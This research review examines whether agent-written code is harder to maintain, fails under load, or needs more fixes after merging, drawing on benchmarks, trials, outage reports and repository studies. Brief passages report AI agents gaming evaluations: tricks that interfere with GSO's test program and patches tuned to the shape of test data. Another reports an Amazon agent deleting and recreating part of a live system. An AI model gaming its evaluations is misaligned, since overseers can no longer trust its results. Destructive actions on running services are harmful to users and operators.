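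Part of the 21.9-point loss follows directly from how the later task is scored. A test that fails at the start counts against the later task unless the agent repairs the fault, and the agent can't see the test. Agents that started from failing code ended with all tests passing only 1.9% of the time. The 7.6-point loss on the new task is more informative because it doesn't count the old failures.

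In the python_unidiff project, a fault in an agent's earlier code led it to fail a later task. The agent, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from a string. It split the string in a way that dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier method and failed for the same reason.

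The published pass rates also indicate roughly when the inherited failures arose. When agents worked from their own code, they failed the first task about 57% of the time and the second about 65%. This implies that in roughly 1,215 of the 1,349 cases (90%), the agent had failed the hidden tests of the preceding task. In the rest, it had passed that task, but the first task's tests were failing, either because the first solution never worked or because the second change broke it.

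Most of the harm in SWE-Maintain was therefore detectable when the agent submitted its patches, rather than delayed. A verifier with the same hidden tests would have given these patches a low reward. This is evidence against the view that code passing a good check usually hides serious problems that appear later. For the faults in this benchmark, the remedy is a more thorough check at the end of each task, and waiting longer would add little.

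Good hidden tests are not always available. SWE-Maintain's tests came mostly from developers who had already solved the problem, but someone asking an agent for a new feature may have no tests for it. A fault in the code would then go unnoticed and the next task would build on it, much as in the experiment.

Some of the failures may also be unfair to the agents. In 26% of the cases with inherited failures, the tests reported missing names or functions that took different inputs than expected, which can happen when an agent chooses a reasonable name that the original developers didn't use. But agents still lost 4.4 points on the new task when the old code ran but gave wrong results, so mismatched names don't explain the whole loss.

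Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests from earlier tasks after every change. Mehta and colleagues already use a reward that penalises breaking those tests, but it usually leaves out tests that earlier tasks left failing, so agents get no credit for fixing them. A developer who wants agents to repair inherited faults would have to add the failing tests to the requested ones.

### A patch that passed two tasks and failed the third

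One case from SWE-Maintain seems to show a delayed consequence. The task was to make parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules, work with Python 3. The old code used the function *xrange*, which Python 3 doesn't have. The human developer defined a replacement once, at the top of the file, along with a list of accepted number types. The agent changed only the places that the task's tests exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one.

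The project's developers later added code that relied on the shared definitions. The third task was to accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests because *xrange* was undefined in code unrelated to that task. The agent solved the same task when it started from the developers' version.

No test of the first two tasks could have revealed this problem, because the code that needed the definitions didn't exist yet. But the people who wrote that later code knew the definitions were there. Someone adding it to the agent's version would probably have seen the error on the first run and fixed it in a line or two, although the agent in this experiment didn't. The case shows that a narrow fix can cause trouble after the code passes the tests for two tasks, but it may overstate how much work that trouble would create.

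Cases like this were uncommon. Among the 619 pairs with passing code, agents succeeded only when starting from the developers' code in 36 and only when starting from their own in 53. Since the researchers ran each version once, some cases in both groups are due to luck.

### How far the result reaches

SWE-Maintain's tasks are small. The median project has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median human solution changes 17 lines in one file. An agent making a change of that size has few chances to choose a bad design, and a bad design has little time to cause problems in a sequence of three tasks. A quarter of the later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones. A tax rate copied into nine files would do no harm in such a sequence unless one of the next two tasks involved taxes.

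The passing code also came from easier tasks. Agents that started from the developers' code passed all tests in 54.3% of the pairs in this group, compared with 23.7% in the group with inherited failures. The reassuring result therefore applies to the kind of task agents can already handle. Also, only about a third of the 647 pairs came after two agent-written changes.

Pan and colleagues looked for features of the earlier changes that might explain when passing code helped or hindered later work. They measured size, complexity, the choice of files and three other properties. None reliably predicted when an agent's own code would hinder it, but with only 36 such cases, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. Among tasks that the agent had failed when starting from the developers' code, it succeeded more often from its own code when the earlier changes were simpler. Earlier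 changes also helped more when they had touched the functions that the next task needed.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* reports more trouble with agent-written code than with human-written code. Pan and colleagues' result suggests that researchers should check whether the agent-written code was passing all its earlier tests before they blame its design.

### People extending code written with an assistant

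The next maintainer may be a person, who could find a tangled function harder to follow than an agent does. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, producing 39 solutions with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second, 75 other developers each added another feature to a randomly assigned solution without using AI, and 40 of them worked on code written with an assistant.

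| Result of the second phase | Code written with an assistant | Code written without one |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average perceived productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

CodeScene, the company where Borg works, developed CodeHealth, a score that falls when code has features known to make it hard to understand. Test coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and perceived productivity comes from a questionnaire.

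None of the four differences was statistically significant. In a second analysis, CodeHealth improved slightly, by about 0.1 points, when the first developer habitually used assistants.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate slowdown. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2024), the trial's published plan, set a target of 128 people for the second phase. With 75 people, the trial had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The 95% interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for code written with an assistant. At the upper end, that code would take about a fifth longer to extend.

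The time measurements were also rough. About half the participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates. They assigned 225 people to the second phase, but any who gave up because the code was too confusing are not in the results.

Borg and colleagues randomly assigned the second developers, which made their two groups comparable. Among the first developers, they gave the assistant to people who already liked working that way, and this group included more Java beginners. Differences in the code could therefore reflect the people as well as the tool, although one analysis adjusted for Java skill and experience with AI.

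The structure of the code did differ a little. When developers extended code written with an assistant, 55% of them made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of those extending code written without one. They also removed such functions more often, in 20% of solutions compared with 9%. As in the tests with agents, these differences had no detectable effect on how well the next person did.

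CodeHealth may also miss the extra work of maintaining more code. The two highest scores in the first phase belonged to heavy users of AI who had added 3,094 and 10,788 lines, while the median in their group was 123. The score is an average over the files, so adding ten thousand tidy lines can raise it. In SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues found that the number of lines predicted later cost better than the other measures they compared.

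### Assistants of 2024 and agents of 2026

The participants in *Echoes of AI* (2025) worked between October 2024 and January 2025. Most of those with an assistant used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, which suggested code or answered questions while a person wrote the program. Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the entire task to an autonomous agent, though a few came close. One of them let the tool do most of the work and compared his role to mentoring a new colleague.

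Code from today's agents could be better because the models are much stronger, or worse because a person may read less of it before accepting it. An experienced developer in the trial described repeatedly steering the assistant away from outdated or careless solutions, and that correction was part of what the experiment measured. In SlopCodeBench and SWE-Maintain, nobody reads the code between tasks. The trial is therefore decent evidence about developers working with an assistant, but weak evidence about code that an agent writes alone.

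### Does passing code carry technical debt?

Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' code becomes messier as it grows, and Pan and colleagues found that code that passes its tests doesn't make the next task harder for an agent. Both can be true if the mess matters little over a few tasks, as the near-zero correlation in SlopCodeBench also suggests. Penalising erosion during training may make code tidier without making it easier to extend.

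The kind of project probably matters too. In an established project, people have already made most of the design decisions, and the agent adds a few lines of code within that design. In SlopCodeBench, the agent makes all of those decisions itself, so a bad one can do more damage. SWE-Maintain's favorable results may therefore not apply to programs that agents build from scratch.

Agents' code could also create extra work for whoever changes it next without causing failures. When agents in SWE-Maintain solved a task from both starting points, they used about 3% more text when starting from their own code, with an interval from 3% less to 8% more. This again suggests little hidden extra work for agents. The result may not apply to people, who have less patience for a 240-line function, and the only trial with human maintainers used code that other people had helped to write.

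For small changes to existing projects, the evidence favours Pan and colleagues' view that passing the earlier tests matters far more than any measured feature of the code's structure. For larger design choices, nobody has yet made the right comparison. Researchers could take an agent's own program at the fourth checkpoint of the code-search problem, write a cleaner version that passes the same tests, and have both agents and people add support for Go, Rust and Java to each version. They would have few programs to start from, since GPT 5.5 passed every test at only 29 of SlopCodeBench's 196 checkpoints. Histories of merged code cover longer periods and larger projects, but they don't include a second version of the same program to show how much work the later changes should have taken.

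## Stress tests and incident reports: code that fails under load

Code can also fail without anyone changing it, because more people use it or it runs for longer. The tests that score a coding agent's work usually send a few small inputs, one at a time, and finish quickly. A live service may handle a million records, serve hundreds of people at once, and run for weeks without a restart.

### How correct code fails at scale

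Suppose an agent writes a routine that finds duplicate customers by comparing each record with the whole list. With *n* records, this takes about *n*² steps. On a computer that performs 100 million steps a second, the routine correctly finds the duplicates among 1,000 records in 0.01 seconds, but it needs 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to do the same for a million records.

Other limits come from resources that requests share. A web service often keeps a pool of open database connections, and each request borrows one and returns it. If there are 20 connections and each request holds one for 0.05 seconds, the service can handle at most

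20 / 0.05 = 400 requests a second

If a service can handle 400 requests a second, waits are short when 300 arrive each second. When 500 arrive each second, the queue grows by 100 every second, so after a minute 6,000 requests are waiting and a new one will take 15 seconds to reach the front.

A leak can take much longer to cause trouble. Suppose the service fails to return a connection once in every 1,000 requests, perhaps because an unusual error skips the line that returns it. At one request a second, the pool is empty after 20,000 requests, or about five and a half hours, and the service stops. Restarting the service refills the pool, so a team that releases new versions several times a day might not discover the leak until a holiday weekend, when nobody releases anything.

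Heavy traffic exposes the same leak sooner. Each lost connection reduces the service's capacity by 20 requests a second. At 300 requests a second, the sixth leak comes after 20 seconds and reduces capacity to 280, which is too little for the traffic.

Requests can also interfere with each other. If two customers try to buy the last ticket at the same moment, both requests may read that one ticket is left before either records a sale, and the shop sells it twice. Programmers call this a *race condition*, and a test that sends one request at a time can't trigger it.

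### What a check could catch today

A verifier could catch the first three faults before an episode ends, but some would take far more resources to catch than others. The table uses the 13,600 attempts in Mehta and colleagues' training run as an example.

| Fault | Check | Time per attempt | Machine time for 13,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic routine | 100,000 records, with a limit of 1 second | 1 second at most | 4 hours at most |
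| Overloaded pool | 500 requests a second for a minute | 1 minute | 227 hours |
| Slow leak | 20,000 requests at 10 a second (a *soak test*) | 33 minutes | 7,556 hours |

A check with 100,000 records, rather than a million, is enough to expose the quadratic routine. At that size, the routine would take 100 seconds, while one that sorts the records first would finish in about 0.02 seconds.

A tester can also shorten the soak test by giving the service only one connection. The first leak then stops the service after 1,000 requests, or 50 seconds, and the total falls to 189 hours. But this only works if the tester suspects a connection leak, and a service that slowly fills its memory or disk would still pass.

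Load tests need a target traffic level. A capacity of 400 requests a second is plenty for a sports club's website but far too low for a ticket seller on the morning of a big sale. If the task doesn't state the expected traffic, a verifier that requires 500 requests a second may penalise an agent for a reasonable choice.

Timing tests also need reserved hardware, because other programs on the same machine would distort the results. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for speeding up slow code, reserved four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory for each test. This limited the 64-processor machine to 16 tests at once, but repeated measurements differed by less than 0.5%.

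The timed workloads ran for only 4.47 seconds on average, while the average task had about 54,000 existing tests covering the code to be changed. Checking that a faster program still works may therefore take longer than measuring its speed. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system for optimising code, runs only the tests that a change affects. This cut the number of tests by 66% to 99% on one set of tasks and by 47% to 98% on another.

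Race conditions need a different method. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark built on 43 textbook problems in concurrent programming, uses *model checking*, which systematically explores possible orders of events instead of waiting for one that triggers a bug. The researchers reviewed its reports by hand and found that 92% of the flagged bugs were real. But the number of possible orders grows quickly. Two processes with 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so the method suits small programs better than whole services.

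### When a load test uses the wrong traffic

Some failures occur only under a combination of conditions that testers didn't anticipate. In July 2026, Microsoft released a fix for the gateway servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365 services such as Exchange. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that the fix contained a fault that could make a server stop responding while its processes competed for the same lock. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The fault was worse on machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests had missed it because they used different traffic and mostly weaker machines with fewer cores.

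In November, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the affected gateway. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic. The fault then appeared at peak hours. Servers stopped responding, and their traffic moved to other servers, which also became overloaded. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point.

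Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools, so the case shows that an experienced company can have this kind of delayed failure without them. The delay also made the fault harder to repair. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, points out that the usual tools for reversing a bad release did not help because the change was months old.

### Agents asked to make code faster

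Most of the measurements of agents concern code that somebody has asked them to speed up. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) collects 102 optimisations that human experts made in 10 codebases. The agent receives the code from before the optimisation and a script that runs slowly. It succeeds if its patch passes the correctness checks and achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up.

The best model tested, Claude 4.0, wrote correct patches in 70% of cases but met the performance target in fewer than 5%. A verifier that checked only correctness would therefore have accepted many patches that were too slow by the benchmark's standard.

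Newer models do much better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44% and GPT-5.5 at 40%. Some of the improvement may come from tricks such as storing answers for reuse or interfering with the test program. The GSO leaderboard now has a second score that penalises these tricks, and it isn't clear which score the 44% is.

*SWE-Perf* (2025) also found a significant gap between models and experts. It measures speed with the repositories' own unit tests. Ma and colleagues consider this a weakness because such tests often don't reflect how a program performs in real use. Their benchmark times a separate, slow workload for each of its 498 tasks, which come from nine Python libraries. The *speedup ratio* is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's.

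| Model | Fails tests | Passes but slower than the original | Passes and faster, but not as fast as the expert's | Passes and faster than the expert's | Average speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% | 0.225 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 11% | 33% | 21% | 0.024 |

The averages understate how well the agents do on a typical task, because Ma and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got the minimum score of 0.001 on the remaining one would average only 0.33. The other columns are a better guide to typical performance. Almost half of Claude 4.5 Opus's patches passed the tests but didn't make the program as fast as the expert's did, and only 1% made it slower.

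The agents often stopped after the first measurable improvement. They tended to add caches or special cases, whereas experts restructured the slow code. Some patches relied on the exact shape of the test data, so the gain would disappear with slightly different inputs. A cache that never deletes old entries may also use more and more memory in a service that runs for weeks, and a workload that ends within seconds won't reveal this.

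Similar problems occur in code that projects have accepted. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), only 11% of coding agents' performance fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. When the researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 gave no significant gain or made things worse. Nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. The sample is small, but the tests supplied with these fixes couldn't show which ones worked.

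### Ordinary requests that don't mention speed

The benchmarks test whether an agent can optimise code on request. The prompt reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page includes instructions to make the script faster, keep the program's behaviour the same, and avoid tuning it only to the inputs shown. Someone who wants a ticket shop usually doesn't give the agent any of these instructions.

Results on one kind of request may not carry over to the other. An agent may be unable to match a specialist's work on a numerical library but write web code that handles plenty of traffic. Another may be able to find duplicates efficiently but compare every pair of records because the example data had ten rows and nobody said the real data would have a million.

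There is little direct evidence about ordinary requests. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) has the most relevant design. *Software aging* is the gradual decline of a long-running program, for example because of a leak. The researchers used Bolt, a platform that builds applications with a language model, to generate four web services from standard prompts. They then stress-tested the services while a script monitored the server. This is a suitable test, but four services built with the same software are too few to show how common such faults are in agent-written code.

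A larger experiment could give agents the same requests with and without a sentence stating the expected traffic, then run the same load tests on all the resulting programs and on programs by human developers. If the agents' programs passed only when the request included that sentence, the agents would be able to write code that handles the load but not do so unprompted. Better instructions might then fix much of the problem without any change to training.

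### Outages after release

The clearest production case is a small one, a document editor called Proof that Dan Shipper built mainly with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-5.4. Shipper runs Every, which publishes newsletters and builds AI tools, and he describes the launch in Every's *When Your Vibe Coded App Goes Viral—And Then Goes Down* (2026). The version he launched was about 10 days old and had been stable enough for his staff to depend on. A small group of subscribers used it too. After the public launch, users created more than 4,000 documents and the app kept crashing all day. Almost a week later, it was "more or less stable".

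The internal trial tested the app with fewer users than the launch attracted. Shipper doesn't identify a specific fault, but he says GPT-5.4 missed obvious weaknesses in the design because it didn't know the best practices for Yjs, a library for live collaboration. He used AI to produce about 140,000 lines of code in under three months without understanding the codebase, and human developers working at that pace might have had similar problems at launch.

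The cause is harder to establish at Amazon. In March 2026, the press reported a six-hour disruption in which shoppers couldn't see product details or complete purchases. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, the company blamed an erroneous code deployment. The Financial Times saw an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and reported that this reference was removed before the staff meeting about the incidents.

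Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code (Fortune, 2026). In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. Tech Brew (2026) mentions another internal document, obtained by Business Insider, that tied a store outage to Amazon's coding assistant Q. These accounts don't establish how long any faulty code had been running or which test it had passed, so they are weak evidence of a delayed failure.

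In an earlier incident, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating part of a live system. Amazon told The Stack that the cause was an engineer's overly broad permissions. Either way, the damage came from an action on a running service, not from code that passed its tests and failed later.

AI can also contribute to outages without writing any of the code. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked outages at several banks and the National Security Agency in November 2026 to badly implemented security patches. AI tools had found the flaws that the patches were meant to fix. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. If AI doubles the number of changes and each is as risky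 as before, the number of failures will also double.

### How often this happens

Surveys suggest that incidents linked to AI are common, but they are little help in estimating the risk of any one change. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In the survey, 81% said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. If a company releases 1,000 AI-assisted changes in six months, and each has a 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident, the company has an 81% chance of at least one incident. The chance would be the same for 1,000 human-written changes with that failure rate, and the survey gives no comparable figure for human-written code.

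More news reports wouldn't settle the matter either. If AI writes 60% of a company's changes and those changes cause 60% of its outages, they are no riskier than the rest. Journalists may also pay more attention to an outage when AI is involved, while companies have reasons to play down its role. Woodruff thinks developers can no longer review code as fast as AI produces it, but he concedes that nobody can point to an outage caused by AI-written code. Proof's outage is arguably a counterexample, though it was far smaller than the ones he discusses.

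To compare the risks of agent-written and human-written code, a company would need to count releases and load-related failures separately for each. It would also need to compare changes of similar difficulty, because if people keep the busiest and most delicate systems for themselves, their code could cause more outages even if it is better.

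## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

Public software projects keep a record of every change, so researchers can look up what later happened to agent-written code. Most of this research uses *pull requests*, proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge into the main version or reject. Merged code has usually passed a person's review as well as any tests, so it is more carefully selected than the patches that earn reward in training.

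### How researchers follow a line of code

Researchers first have to identify which code an agent wrote. Agents leave traces such as an account name, a branch name that begins with "codex/", or a note in the commit message listing Claude as co-author. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) manually checked 325 merged pull requests with such traces. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them and shared the work with a person in another 22%. A person had done everything in 6%, and the rest were unclear.

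The opposite mistake, counting AI-written code as human-written, is harder to measure because a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot leaves no trace. This mistake makes real differences look smaller. Suppose 6% of AI-written lines and 3% of human-written lines later need a bug fix, a ratio of 2. If a third of the lines labelled human actually came from AI, the rate for that group is 4%, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

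The next step is to track each line until a later commit changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, and those merged recently have had little time to change. *Survival analysis* deals with this by counting each line only for as long as the researchers could observe it. Suppose 10 of 100 lines change in their first month, and another 40 were merged only a month before the study ended. If 5 of the remaining 50 change in their second month, the estimated share still unchanged after two months is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A *survival curve* plots this share over time.

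The *hazard ratio* compares how quickly two groups change. A ratio of 0.8 means that, at any given age, an agent's unchanged line is 20% less likely than a human's to change in the next short period. If the ratio *h* stays constant,

share of agent lines unchanged = (share of human lines unchanged)ʰ

If 60% of human lines are unchanged after a year, a ratio of 0.8 implies about 66% for the agent's lines.

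### How long agents' code lasts

GitClear, a company that analyses code, reported in 2024 that developers were rewriting or reverting more of their new code within two weeks as AI assistants spread. Rahman and colleagues tested whether agents' code is similarly short-lived. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, so they observed every line for at least five months. Some projects rewrite their code far more often than others, so the researchers compared agent and human lines within the same project.

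| Agent lines compared with human lines | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All agents, each pull request counts equally | 0.83 | 0.75–0.93 |
| All agents, each line counts equally | 0.91 | 0.69–1.20 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.69 | 0.57–0.84 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.75 | 0.59–0.94 |
| Devin | 0.96 | 0.82–1.11 |
| Claude Code | 1.66 | 0.81–3.41 |
| Cursor | 1.81 | 0.91–3.60 |

In the rows for single agents, each pull request counts equally. No version of the analysis showed code from agents as a group changing sooner than human code. The two changed at the same rate in the first two weeks, the period GitClear looked at.

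Agents' code may also last longer than human code, but this is less certain. When each pull request counts equally, 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines had changed by the end of the observation period. When each line counts equally, a few very large pull requests dominate the result, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. A single pull request contributed 42% of the lines from the coding agent Devin. The results for Claude Code and Cursor are based on only 31 and 44 pull requests, respectively.

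The comparison with human code also depends on when the code was merged. Half of the human and Devin pull requests had been merged by 9 April 2025, but the other agents did not reach half until 18 June. Among pull requests merged from 16 May onwards, Devin's code also outlasted human code, with a ratio of 0.61. When Rahman and colleagues compared the other four agents' code only with human code merged in the same project and month, the ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. These four agents' apparent advantage may therefore come partly from timing.

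A line can go unchanged for reasons other than its quality. About 36% of the lines from those four agents were in test files, compared with 24% of human lines, and people tend to leave test files alone. Adjusting for the type and history of each file moved the overall ratio from 0.83 to 0.88. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that developers may avoid agents' code because they find it hard to understand, or that the code may never run in production.

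Whether agent-written code survives also depends heavily on how often its file changes. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether someone would change it than the words in its code. Their results are good evidence that people don't quickly throw away agents' code, but only weak evidence that the code is sound.

### Bug fixes after the merge

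Developers also edit good code to add features, so the reason for a later change is better evidence of code quality than the change itself. Sawada and colleagues compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 popular projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many later commits as the people's files. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of all later commits to the agents' files and 16.8% of those to the people's files. New features made up 21.8% for agents and 15.1% for people, which may mean that the agents' first versions were less complete.

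In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent and human lines changed at similar rates overall (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45), but bug fixes changed agent lines at a 51% higher rate. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) similarly reports that, in a sample of 6,774 merged agent pull requests, the odds of a verified follow-up fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Rahman and colleagues cite the paper's 30-day rates as 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people, or about one extra fix for every 75 merges.

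In Rahman and colleagues' data, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent lines and 32.5% of those that changed human lines. One kind of line could still need fixing more often than the other, because these figures are shares of commits and not rates per line. If agents' code needed twice as many fixes and twice as many changes of every other kind, the share of fixes would stay the same.

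Sorting commits by purpose is also error-prone. Rahman and colleagues used keywords, and found that matching parts of words made testing and security work look much more common in changes to agents' code. The search matched "auth" in the "Co-authored-by" label that agents add to their commits. The researchers switched to matching whole words, but did not check the results against hand-labelled commits. Xia and Miller checked their method on 100 commits, and it agreed almost perfectly with a person's labels.

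*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) warns that readers can't yet tell whether studies like these disagree about the agents or only about how to measure them. The studies differ in how long they follow the code, how they identify its author, and whether they compare code within projects or across them. Still, Xia and Miller counted fixes per line and *Who Finishes the Job?* counted them per merge, and both found more for agents. These rates are better evidence about the risk of faults than the share of commits that are fixes, so agents' merged code probably needs somewhat more correction.

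If agents' code contained many slow-acting faults, the gap in bug fixes should widen as the code ages. In Xia and Miller's data, the gap opened soon after merging, and the two curves then stayed roughly parallel. This looks more like the result of ordinary mistakes that users or other developers soon notice. Better tests might have caught many of them, as in SWE-Maintain. But Xia and Miller could not statistically distinguish the early effect from the later one, and a year is too short to reveal faults that depend on a rare event or a major redesign.

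### Reverts, security and review

A *revert* undoes an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem or nobody wanted it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a matched human group. Maintainers reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate. According to Rahman and colleagues, Kraishan also found that maintainers reverted Devin's pull requests more often. Xia and Miller's estimate for all agents, a hazard ratio of 1.42 with an interval from 0.57 to 3.54, is too imprecise to show whether maintainers revert agents' changes more or less often than people's.

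Codex's low rate may partly reflect how people use it. A developer starts the task and reviews the result before opening a pull request, so many bad patches never enter the data. When an agent opens its own pull requests, its bad patches aren't filtered out this way.

The findings on security conflict more directly. Kraishan found that the odds of a suspicious security pattern were 37% lower in agents' code, mainly because it contained fewer passwords and fewer commands that run text as code. Xia and Miller found that agents' code had 14% more security warnings per line, and that severe warnings were 51% more common. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, while Xia and Miller's run to May 2026, so the agents and the ways people used them had changed. The two analyses may also have covered different patterns.

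Review before merging seems to matter, although the evidence is weak. In Xia and Miller's data, agents' lines changed faster relative to human lines in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. The interval only just excludes no effect, and the six project features they examined together explained only 6% of the variation. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

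### Who does the later work

A higher rate of fixes adds less work for developers if agents fix their own mistakes. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports that the same agent made 69.6% of the verified fixes to agent pull requests. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent lines. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of all later commits to agents' files.

These figures measure different things, because Sawada and colleagues counted every kind of change, not just fixes. They left out Codex because it doesn't appear as the author of its commits, and they recognised the other agents only by their account names. A commit that a developer made with an agent's help but under their own name would count as human work, so the 83% may overstate how much people did without AI.

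People still seem to do a substantial part of the repair work. Xia and Miller estimate that when the agent-written share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a human commit in the next month was corrective were 8.6% higher. For a project where 20% of human commits had been corrective, that would mean about 21.4%. The increase is small and could have other causes, such as a project adding features quickly and using agents to do it.

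### Warnings that stay in the code

Some problems remain because nobody fixes them. *Static analysis* searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) applied it to 302,600 commits with explicit signs of AI authorship, from 6,299 projects. They scanned each changed file before and after the commit, and counted a warning as new if it appeared only in the second scan and on a line that the commit had changed.

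They then scanned the latest version of the project for the same warning. Line numbers shift as people edit a file, so they matched each warning by the rule that triggered it and the code around it. They also tracked renamed files.

| Type of issue | Number introduced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells, such as unused variables | 432,748 | 89.3% |
| Correctness issues, such as undefined variables | 28,931 | 6.0% |
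| Security issues, such as unsafe file paths | 22,687 | 4.7% |

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any of these issues. AI-authored commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added, but they added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version. They had no comparison group of human-written code, so this doesn't show that AI-written code is worse. They cite earlier research in which code smells also persisted for a long time in human-written projects.

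Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to still be present (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%), so most of the issues that disappeared must have done so quickly. This is surprising because Rahman and colleagues found that most agent-written lines stayed unchanged for months. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues scanned every branch of each project, including drafts that developers may have corrected or abandoned before merging. They also counted an issue as gone if someone deleted the file containing it.

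The true share may be quite different from 22.7%. Liu and colleagues checked 99 issues by hand, and their published accuracy scores imply that 48 of them, or about 48%, were still present. They drew the 99 from a small set of commits, so the sample may not represent the whole dataset, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the 22.7% figure.

A warning also doesn't always mean that the code will fail. About 14% of the warnings in the same check were false alarms, and others, such as those about unused variables, may never cause trouble, but some pointed to real errors. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the error remained for more than three weeks. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin introduced an undefined variable that remained for 42 days before a maintainer removed it.

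Another of Devin's commits, from December 2024, sent requests to a search service without a time limit, so the program may wait forever if the service ever stops responding. The fault was still there when Liu and colleagues looked. Static analysis could flag it when the agent submitted the code, even though its consequences would appear only later.

The same is true of every issue in the study, since scans of each new commit found them all. A developer could easily add these scans to a verifier. They would catch undefined variables and missing time limits, but rewarding an agent for fewer warnings of every kind might mostly produce tidier code, and tidier code didn't help agents pass later tasks in SlopCodeBench.

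### Projects that adopted Cursor

Tracking individual lines can miss problems that spread across a whole project. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor settings file. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had similar earlier activity but did not adopt Cursor.

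The study uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much the two groups changed over the same months. If warnings rise from 100 to 150 in projects that adopt Cursor and from 100 to 115 in similar projects, the estimated effect is 150/115, an increase of about 30%. This assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. The groups had similar trends before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

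| Measure | Average effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

Projects sped up at first, adding three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase had disappeared after two months. Warnings and code complexity stayed higher.

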